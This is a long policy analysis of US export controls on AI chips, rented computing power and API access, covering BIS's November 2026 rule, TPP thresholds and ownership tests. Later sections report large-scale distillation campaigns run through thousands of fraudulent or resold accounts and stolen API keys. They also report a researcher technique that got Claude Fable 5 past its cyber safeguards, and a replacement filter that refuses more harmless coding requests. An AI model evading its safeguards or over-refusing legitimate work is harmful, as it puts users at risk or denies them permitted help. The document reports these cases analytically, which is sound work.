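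Whether a control test or an ownership threshold works better depends largely on who applies it. The Commerce Department can use a wide control test in its technology rules because its own officials investigate one supplier at a time, as they did with Kaspersky. When thousands of private companies do the checking, a fixed ownership threshold works better. American practice mostly combines the two: companies apply an automatic 50% threshold, and officials can name particular buyers on grounds of control. OFAC warns businesses to be careful with companies in which blocked persons have a large minority stake or another form of control, because OFAC may sanction those companies next.

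Combining an ownership threshold with naming individual buyers only works if officials keep naming them. BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule partly because naming subsidiaries one by one took too much of its time, and an understaffed agency will fall behind in the same way on companies just below the threshold, at 49% ownership.

Lowering the threshold to 25% would reduce the number of such cases, and BIS asked for comments on whether 50% was too high. A 25% threshold would also cover companies like E in the table if their listed investor held slightly more, even though someone else plainly runs the business. That may be acceptable for weights, because a leak is permanent, but for ordinary API accounts, providers would have to research the minority shareholders of many harmless customers.

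For chips and rented computing power, the strongest automatic rule would combine the headquarters test with the 50 percent rule. The headquarters test covers a company run from Shanghai with shareholders scattered across Europe, and the 50 percent rule covers an Irish joint venture of a listed firm. Exporters of advanced chips applied both for six weeks in 2025 and will do so again if the suspension lapses in January 2027.

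### Nationality

Rules that attribute people to countries can exclude people because of their origins. Commenters on the data rule worried that American institutions would read it as a ban on sharing data with any researcher who holds a Chinese or Russian passport. The Justice Department replied that its definition of a covered person "follows risk, not race, nationality, or ethnicity". A Russian citizen who lives in France is not covered unless they work for a covered company or a listed government, or the Attorney General designates them. Anyone in the United States is a US person whatever their passport, and is not covered unless designated. The Canadian contractor in the earlier example is covered, although Canada is on no list.

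The reply is convincing about the text of the rule, but in practice the burden still falls mainly on Chinese citizens, because they make up most of China's residents. A company that has to decide quickly may also use a passport or a surname as a shortcut, since these are easier to check than where someone lives or who employs them. The department declined to prescribe how companies should screen people, which leaves room for this.

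The only serious argument for a citizenship test is that a government can put pressure on emigrants through their relatives or property at home, which a residence test does not account for. But a citizenship test would also cover dissidents, refugees and engineers who left because they did not want to work under that government. It would also be a poor predictor of who might act for that government, since an intelligence service can recruit someone with a Canadian passport.

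Classifying people by country of birth would do a lot of harm in AI, because so many of the field's researchers were born in China and work elsewhere. A rule based on residence and employment would not restrict these researchers, but it would cover any of them who went to work for a Chinese laboratory. If officials have evidence that a particular emigrant is acting for a listed government, they can designate that person individually.

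## Writing the rule for chips and rented computing power

Until November 2026, the headquarters test restricted which companies could buy advanced chips but generally not which could rent them. This distinction came from a position BIS took long before it controlled AI chips.

### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion, its formal answer to a question about how the export rules apply. BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to those rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley.

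On this view, a customer who logs in to a distant server receives only results, not the machine or its code. BIS treated software the same way. A company could let foreigners run a program on its American server without exporting the program, as long as they could not download it and received no code or licence key.

The opinions became a problem for BIS after it began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, could not have imported Nvidia's A100 without a licence. It rented access to the chip through cloud providers and third parties, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

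### How the November 2026 control works

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which has applied since 19 November 2026 even though the agency is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. The rule's provisions on rented computing power are in section 744.24 of title 15 of the federal regulations.

Under the rule, BIS still controls the chips and not the rental of computing power. Section 744.24 is an end-use control, so whether a company needs a licence depends on what the chips will be used for, wherever they are going. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, ship them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain customers. The Wiley note finds that the rule narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning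 it. This is more accurate than AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary that describes the rule as treating remote access as an export.

Those customers are the companies tied to Country Group D:5 or Macau under the headquarters test. Their access can be direct or indirect, as when they rent through a reseller.

#### Knowledge

A supplier needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the use at the time of the transaction. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. A distributor would have trouble claiming that it did not know if, for example, it shipped 3,000 H200s to a new data centre company without asking who had booked them, and the payment came from a bank in Shenzhen.

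The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence". They have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 or Macau. A data centre has to ask about a customer's 5% Chinese shareholder, even though the need for a licence depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

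#### Changes of use

Chips often stay in a data centre for years while its customers change. Suppose a Japanese operator imported 2,000 H200s for Japanese customers in 2025, and in January 2027 agrees to rent 900 of them to a company in Shanghai. Although the chips have not moved, export law treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator now needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

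This clause brings the control close to regulating the rental itself. Without it, an operator could buy chips for an innocent customer, wait a month, and rent them to anyone.

#### Foreign-made servers

US export rules generally do not cover a machine built abroad if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, an exemption known as the *de minimis* rule. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so a covered American chip remains subject to the control after a Taiwanese manufacturer builds it into a server, however little of the server's value it represents.

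#### Recommender systems

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows each user. It reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because large Chinese internet companies depend on these systems.

The exemption is also hard to check, because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model. A customer could rent 5,000 H200s to recommend videos and use some of them for something else at night. Unlike an API provider, a cloud company that rents out whole machines may not know what is running on them. Unless it monitors its customers' work, the exemption depends largely on what they say they are doing.

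#### Licences and deadlines

BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect can complete the journey by 21 December 2026 if they meet certain conditions.

#### Chips made to order

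A listed company could also design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. Under an earlier rule, when a factory or packaging company handles an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. Without that presumption, a designer could describe an AI chip as a phone chip, and the factory might have no way to tell.

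Manufacturers can overcome the presumption in several ways, but the November rule removes some of them depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS says it wants oversight of companies that use factories in third countries to get chips they could not buy.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

BIS defines a "significant" amount of computing power as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which takes 758 H100s or H200s. Nvidia's customers usually install these chips in servers of eight, so this is about 95 servers. Reaching the threshold takes only 200 of the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia sells many of these in racks of 72, and three racks exceed the threshold.

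Dividing TPP by the length of the numbers in bits gives the speed in trillions of operations per second, which shows how long these chips would take to train a model. For 8-bit numbers, the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1,500,000 trillion operations per second,

or 1.5 × 10¹⁸. A useful yardstick for a very large model is 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control model weights. That was about twice the amount used for Meta's Llama 405B, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025). At this speed, it would take

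10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 67 million seconds,

or 2.1 years. With 16-bit numbers, which developers have often used for training, the chips run at half the speed and the time doubles to 4.2 years. Real training also falls well short of a chip's theoretical peak.

| | H100 or H200 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 60,000 |
| Chips needed to reach the threshold | 758 | 200 |
| Their combined speed with 8-bit numbers, in operations per second | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
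| Time for 10²⁵ operations at peak speed | 77 days | 116 days |
| Time for 10²⁶ operations at peak speed | 2.1 years | 3.2 years |
| Time for 10²⁶ operations at a third of peak speed | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |

BIS counts Blackwell chips at their higher 4-bit score, so a customer that trains with 8-bit numbers gets a third less computing power at the threshold from Blackwell chips than from H200s.

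#### What the threshold stops

A Chinese laboratory that stays below the threshold can't rent enough computing power to train a very large model in a reasonable time. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at a third of peak speed, it would need about 19,500 H100s, or 26 times the threshold. Any one data centre that rented out that many would need a licence, and would have trouble claiming it was unaware of the customer.

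BIS could have set a much higher threshold if it cared only about training the largest models, but its explanation also refers to running advanced models. Running a model takes far less computing power for each user but continues for as long as the model is in service. A company that serves a popular chatbot from rented chips could easily need more than 758 of them.

#### What it leaves out

The threshold still allows the training of smaller models. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the same run would take about five months on 757 H100s, just below the threshold. The threshold also allows adapting an existing open-weight model, which usually takes a small fraction of the computation needed to train one from scratch.

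TPP measures speed, so it doesn't reflect how long a customer keeps the chips. Suppose one customer rents 10,000 H200s for three days and another rents 757 for a year. Only the three-day rental needs a licence, even though the one-year customer performs about nine times as many operations at peak speed with 8-bit numbers (about 4.7 × 10²⁵, compared with about 5 × 10²⁴).

A rule could instead limit the total operations a customer can buy over a year, much as the data rule adds up a year's sales to the same foreign buyer. Cloud companies already bill by the hour, so they have most of the records they would need. But a customer could still rent a very large cluster for a short time without exceeding an annual limit, so a drafter might want both limits.

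The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are networked to work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. But the rule does not appear to add up what a customer rents from separate providers whose data centres are not linked. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of three such providers. It would struggle to train one large model across all three sites, but could use the chips for separate experiments or to serve users.

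It is also unclear whether BIS counts each customer separately. Its explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If a Singapore data centre rents 100 H200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms, it provides 15.8 million TPP in total but only 1.6 million to each. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

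The following invented cases assume that the supplier knows who the customer is.

| Who rents what | Total TPP | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai firm rents 700 H200s in Tokyo | 11.1 million | No |
| A Shanghai firm rents 800 H200s in Tokyo | 12.7 million | Yes |
| A Shanghai firm's wholly owned Irish subsidiary rents 800 H200s in Tokyo | 12.7 million | Yes |
| A Shanghai firm rents 400 H200s at each of two linked data centres | 12.7 million | Yes |
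| A Shanghai firm rents 400 H200s from each of two unconnected providers | 6.3 million each | Apparently not |
| A start-up that has moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore rents 800 H200s in Tokyo | 12.7 million | No |
| A Chinese retailer rents 5,000 H200s in Tokyo to recommend products | 79.2 million | No |
| A Shanghai firm rents 5,000 H200s in Virginia | 79.2 million | Apparently not |

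The Virginia case follows from how BIS wrote the rule. The rule requires a licence only when someone exports the chips, ships them between foreign countries or transfers them within a foreign country. Chips installed in the United States may never move in any of these ways. BIS describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers". The US government can inspect a data centre in the United States more easily than one abroad, but a Chinese customer can train the same model in either.

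### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

Morrison Foerster says that the BIS rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. This matters because an operator whose past rentals were legal only has to apply for a licence, while one whose chips already needed a licence may be liable for past violations.

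Operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, which said that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. They can also cite BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, which told bona fide data centre operators who were otherwise following the rules that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their chips.

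But the same guidance confirmed that the licence requirement of November 2023 still applied to advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. BIS could argue that this covered a data centre built for one Chinese customer, especially if the customer had chosen the chips and paid for them in advance. The argument is much weaker for a cloud company with hundreds of customers, of whom only a few are Chinese. The 2009 opinion concerned the sale of computing capacity, so a company that bought chips on a Chinese customer's behalf could not necessarily rely on it.

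BIS says existing operators that don't get a licence by February "face future export restrictions". This gives them an incentive to comply even if it is unclear whether their earlier conduct was legal. The incentive is strong for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but one that has finished buying could keep its Chinese customers and accept the restrictions. BIS does not specify in its explanation how long the restrictions would last or whether they would extend to an operator's affiliates.

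### The cost to cloud companies

AIAIAI.FYI reports an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that customers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business in the two and a half weeks after the rule took effect. The figure is hard to interpret because a delayed contract may go ahead once the customer or data centre gets a licence, and the rule is meant to stop contracts with Chinese customers above the threshold. The estimate would be stronger evidence against the rule if it showed how much of that business came from customers with no tie to a listed country.

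Other companies bear costs too. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. This could keep them below the threshold, but would make it harder to move work to idle machines, one of the main ways cloud companies keep costs down.

The burden of checking customers was already growing before November. In January, Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) advised cloud companies to prepare to verify their customers and document individual transactions. In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) described data centres as on the "front lines of national security laws", expected to investigate customers in return for access to controlled chips. The threshold exempts many small providers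 from the licence requirement because they don't have 758 H200s to rent. It helps medium-sized providers less, because they have to find out who is behind each large customer and may have no staff who can read Chinese company records.

Another objection concerns competition with China, which *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), a CSIS analysis, also discusses. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond to the rule by training models in China and running them on chips overseas. That would make the rule partly counterproductive, because training would move from foreign data centres, which can cut off Chinese customers, to computers in China that the US government cannot shut down.

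The strength of this objection depends on how many good chips Chinese laboratories can get at home. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If that is right, many laboratories have an alternative to renting abroad. They would still lose a lawful source of the newest chips, and would have to pay for smuggled ones or use less powerful Chinese ones.

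### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS direct authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*, the Senate version, S. 3519, comes from two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. As of early December 2026, the act does not appear to have become law.

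The November rule has made the act less urgent but has not replaced it. The think tank IAPS argued in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that export law did not clearly cover rented computing power, and that BIS needed Congress to settle its authority. BIS has now found a way to regulate much of this business through its power over the chips. This works well when chips are about to be shipped, and reasonably well when an operator abroad changes what it uses them for. It does not seem to work for chips that never leave the United States, but the act would let BIS regulate a foreign customer's access to them.

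The act would also partly protect the policy from a change of mind at BIS. The agency created its exemption for cloud computing with an advisory opinion and narrowed it with a regulation, so a later administration could widen it again without asking Congress. Under the act, BIS would still decide which customers need a licence and how much computing power they may rent, but nobody could argue that it lacked the power to act.

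IAPS also criticised the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly, and recommended a wider definition. A definition that covers only some kinds of cloud service would encourage providers to offer the same computing power in another form, but one that covers everything online could require BIS to oversee ordinary software subscriptions unrelated to AI.

### Chips sold to China under licence

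The November rule kept the licence requirement for selling advanced chips directly to China and the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January for the H200 and MI325X. That review still does not cover more powerful chips such as Blackwell. The number of H200s that reach China depends on BIS approvals and on orders from Chinese companies.

BIS now decides case by case whether a Chinese company can import H200s and whether a foreign data centre can rent that company more than 758 of them. If BIS mainly wants to keep control, it should generally prefer the rental, because the data centre can end it at any time. A rental licence can also limit the number of chips and set an end date, and BIS can refuse to renew it if the customer breaks the conditions.

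Renting has an important disadvantage for BIS, because Chinese companies could rent the newest chips abroad, while BIS would at most let them import older ones. If BIS licensed large rentals of Blackwell chips, a Chinese laboratory could train a better model than it could on imported H200s. BIS could reduce this risk by allowing rentals only of chips it would also let the customer import. It could also license rentals for running models but not for training them, though the data centre would then have to check which the customer was doing.

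## Writing the rule for access through APIs and apps

US law now restricts large rentals of chips, but it mostly doesn't restrict access to models through APIs and chat apps. Treasury sanctions bar Americans from supplying many services to places such as Cuba and Iran, but in early December 2026 no general export rule named the countries whose people may not use an American AI model. BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export. AI companies have therefore set most of the limits themselves, in their terms of service.

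### The companies' own lists

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and treats every other place as unsupported. This approved list is long and does not follow the government's categories. It includes Afghanistan, which is in Country Group D:5, but not China. Unlike the Attorney General under the data rule, a company can leave a country out without giving a reason.

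Providers differ more in how they treat Chinese-owned customers outside China. According to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google had both confirmed selling advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI replied that it strictly forbids direct access from China but lets some companies with Chinese ownership use its services from supported places. Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers even in those places.

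These sales were legal. The Pentagon has put all three Chinese parent companies on its section 1260H list of companies it links to China's military, but that list does not bar American firms from selling them AI services. Alibaba is challenging its place on the list in court.

### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic refused service in China and other unsupported regions, but companies from those regions kept using its Claude models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In early September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the refusal to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of such a region, wherever it operates. This includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could all be affected, according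 to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic's main reason, which resembles the Justice Department's, is that the Chinese government can compel a company to share data or help intelligence services, wherever the company operates. Anthropic also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products for the military, or distil it to improve their own models and compete with American firms. Anthropic is one of those firms, so preventing distillation serves its commercial interest as well as national security.

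Anthropic's policy bars companies under the "control" of an unsupported region and gives ownership above 50% as one case, so Anthropic could also refuse a firm whose 45% Chinese shareholder appoints its directors. Such a firm cannot tell in advance whether Anthropic will refuse it. A private seller can refuse business on a judgment call, but the government would need to give the firm clearer notice.

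The policy does not appear to have loosened since. In February 2026 Anthropic described it more broadly, saying it does not sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, without specifying an ownership percentage. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

The best argument for a common rule is that when one provider refuses a customer, the customer mostly moves to another. As long as OpenAI and Google accept the Singapore subsidiaries that Anthropic refuses, Anthropic loses the revenue and the Chinese parents still get an American model, though not their first choice.

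### What a provider can see

An API provider never sees its customer's passport or shareholder agreement unless it asks. It has to infer a country from other information.

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | Where the bank or card issuer is | A foreign subsidiary's card, a reseller's account, a stolen card |
| Phone number | Where an operator issued the number | Where the person now lives or works |
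| Network address | Roughly where the connection enters the internet | Anyone who connects through a server in another country |
| Company records | Registered owners and head office | Nominees, control by contract, and individuals with no company |
| Pattern of use | What the account does, and whether other accounts behave alike | Who is behind the account, unless something else identifies them |

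These signals also produce false alarms. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that customers may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported country, and may still get an error after coming home. It also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country, which would block a Chinese student in London who pays with a Shanghai bank card.

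A provider often can't see who its customers' users are. When a software company builds Claude into its product, Anthropic has a contract with that company, but the company's users may be anywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests can also come from internal tools and autonomous agents, without anyone logging in. To apply a country rule to its customers' users, the provider has to make those customers check them.

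### Distillation through thousands of accounts

The distillation campaigns of 2026 tested these signals. In a 12 February memo to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of any provider.

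| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba (people linked to it) | Over 28.8 million, through about 25,000 accounts |
| September 2026 | Alibaba (one operation) | 151 million |

The June figure comes from a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren and covers 22 April to 5 June. The September figure comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News. The two Alibaba figures may overlap.

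Spread over the accounts, these totals look ordinary. The June campaign comes to

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 1,150 exchanges per account,

or about 26 a day for six and a half weeks. A programmer can easily send that many requests, so a limit on each account would have caught little unless it also hurt honest customers.

Anthropic found the February campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. The prompts concentrated on a few skills valuable for training, such as coding and using software tools. Many asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which gives another model examples to imitate.

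Anthropic then had to work out who was behind the accounts. It traced some of DeepSeek's to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical information sent with each request, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and checked the timing against the company's published product plans. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which corroborated some of the findings.

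Commercial proxy services made the work harder by buying access to American models in bulk and reselling it to people whom the developers would refuse. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. According to ClawBeat, the campaigns disclosed in September also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. A stolen key is particularly hard to catch with a country rule because the provider's records show the legitimate customer.

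Some of the September accusations concern serving customers rather than building a training set. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories forwarded their own customers' prompts to Claude and passed off its answers as theirs, exposing sensitive military and government data. If so, people who thought they were using a Chinese service were using an American one, against Anthropic's wishes.

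#### The government's account and its weak points

The US government backed the accusations in September 2026 in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

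Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't released them by then. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download, so using it required no fraudulent account. These errors weaken the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, but they don't undermine Anthropic's evidence about its own platform.

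DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes Anthropic as treating the matter as one of national security and using it to justify American chip controls. Anthropic did use it to defend the controls, arguing that distillation partly explains Chinese laboratories' rapid progress, which others had taken as proof that the controls were failing. Anthropic's interest in that conclusion is a reason for caution, but it does not refute the account data.

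Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The complaint is about fraudulent access and breach of contract, not distillation itself. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

In their advisory, the agencies recommend that providers watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate. They also want providers to compare findings with each other, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. The advisory does not address the risk that a legitimate customer under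 false suspicion would get worse answers and never know why.

### The order of June 2026

The US government has directly restricted access to particular models only once by export order, and it did not use a country list.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

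The order applied everywhere, including inside the United States and inside Anthropic. Export law treats anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. A British engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's offices and a customer in Ottawa therefore needed a licence, while a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Ohio did not.

The letter took effect as soon as Anthropic received it, at 5:21 in the afternoon. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access. Its other models stayed available.

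The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld only what foreign users could get elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

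The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and both models returned on 1 July, though Mythos 5 only for a limited set of organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

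#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, according to the legal forum Just Security. No earlier letter is known to have covered a particular AI model.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision is a country-based control,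 but he used it against foreigners of every nationality.

A more basic question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable does not appear to release the model. Under US regulations, a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export to that person's country. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and Fable's users see only its replies, not its weights, architecture or source code.

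The Commerce Department could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to a release. The essay's counterargument is that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release of the source code. The analogy is good. Distillation on the scale Anthropic reports is more than theoretical, but it produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy of its weights.

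The essay also considers the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. This would cover answers such as detailed help with a weapon, but it would not support a licence requirement for every prompt. The letter did not identify any such item.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the question undecided. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

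#### Why analysts call it licensing

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The letter to Anthropic followed ten days later. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

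In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a series of steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats GPT-5.6 as the test of whether the government had singled out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the opposite side of politics, reaches a similar conclusion to Conner's in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

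The administration reportedly finished its framework for new models in early August but did not publish it. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to these models, but it is a worse system than ordinary export licensing, under which a chip exporter can read the threshold, look up the country and apply. Conner accepts that the government may need power to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to a power with no public standard and no clear route to a court, held by a president with a record of punishing opponents. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over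 military contracts.

A country list is easier to enforce by region or company than by citizenship. Anthropic can refuse a region or a company using the signals it already has, but it could not sort hundreds of millions of users by citizenship in an evening. A rule limited to six countries would have raised the same problem if it had been based on citizenship.

### What a statutory list would add

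Congress could settle the legal question by giving BIS authority over remote access, as the House's Remote Access Security Act would. BIS would then have to decide which models to control, since it removed its only classification for model weights in November. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category that BIS keeps for newly controlled items. A sanctions law is another option, since the Treasury's measures against Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the exemption for "informational materials" could protect a chatbot's answers.

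The case for a list is strongest where a model gives a foreign state a capability that it could not easily get otherwise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that the company links to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude to build phishing systems, sort stolen data and rewrite its malware whenever security software detected it. The case is also strong for large-scale distillation, which can transfer some of a model's abilities to systems that the provider can't switch off.

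But Anthropic already refused customers from Russia and China, so a statute would only have repeated a prohibition that these users were breaking. The same report describes a French-speaking criminal who used an API key stolen from a victim, whom no list of adversaries would cover. A statute would do more about customers who don't hide who they are. If it used an ownership or headquarters test, it would stop OpenAI and Google from selling to the Singapore subsidiaries that Anthropic turns away. It could also penalise resellers, with whom a developer may have no contract, and, as the data rule does, make providers report customers they refuse.

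Most of the harm would fall on ordinary users in listed countries, including students, translators, small software firms, and dissidents who have reason to distrust a Chinese chatbot. The leading American services already exclude many of them, but a statutory ban could last for decades, whereas a company can change its terms in a week. Chinese-owned businesses abroad and their local staff would also lose access.

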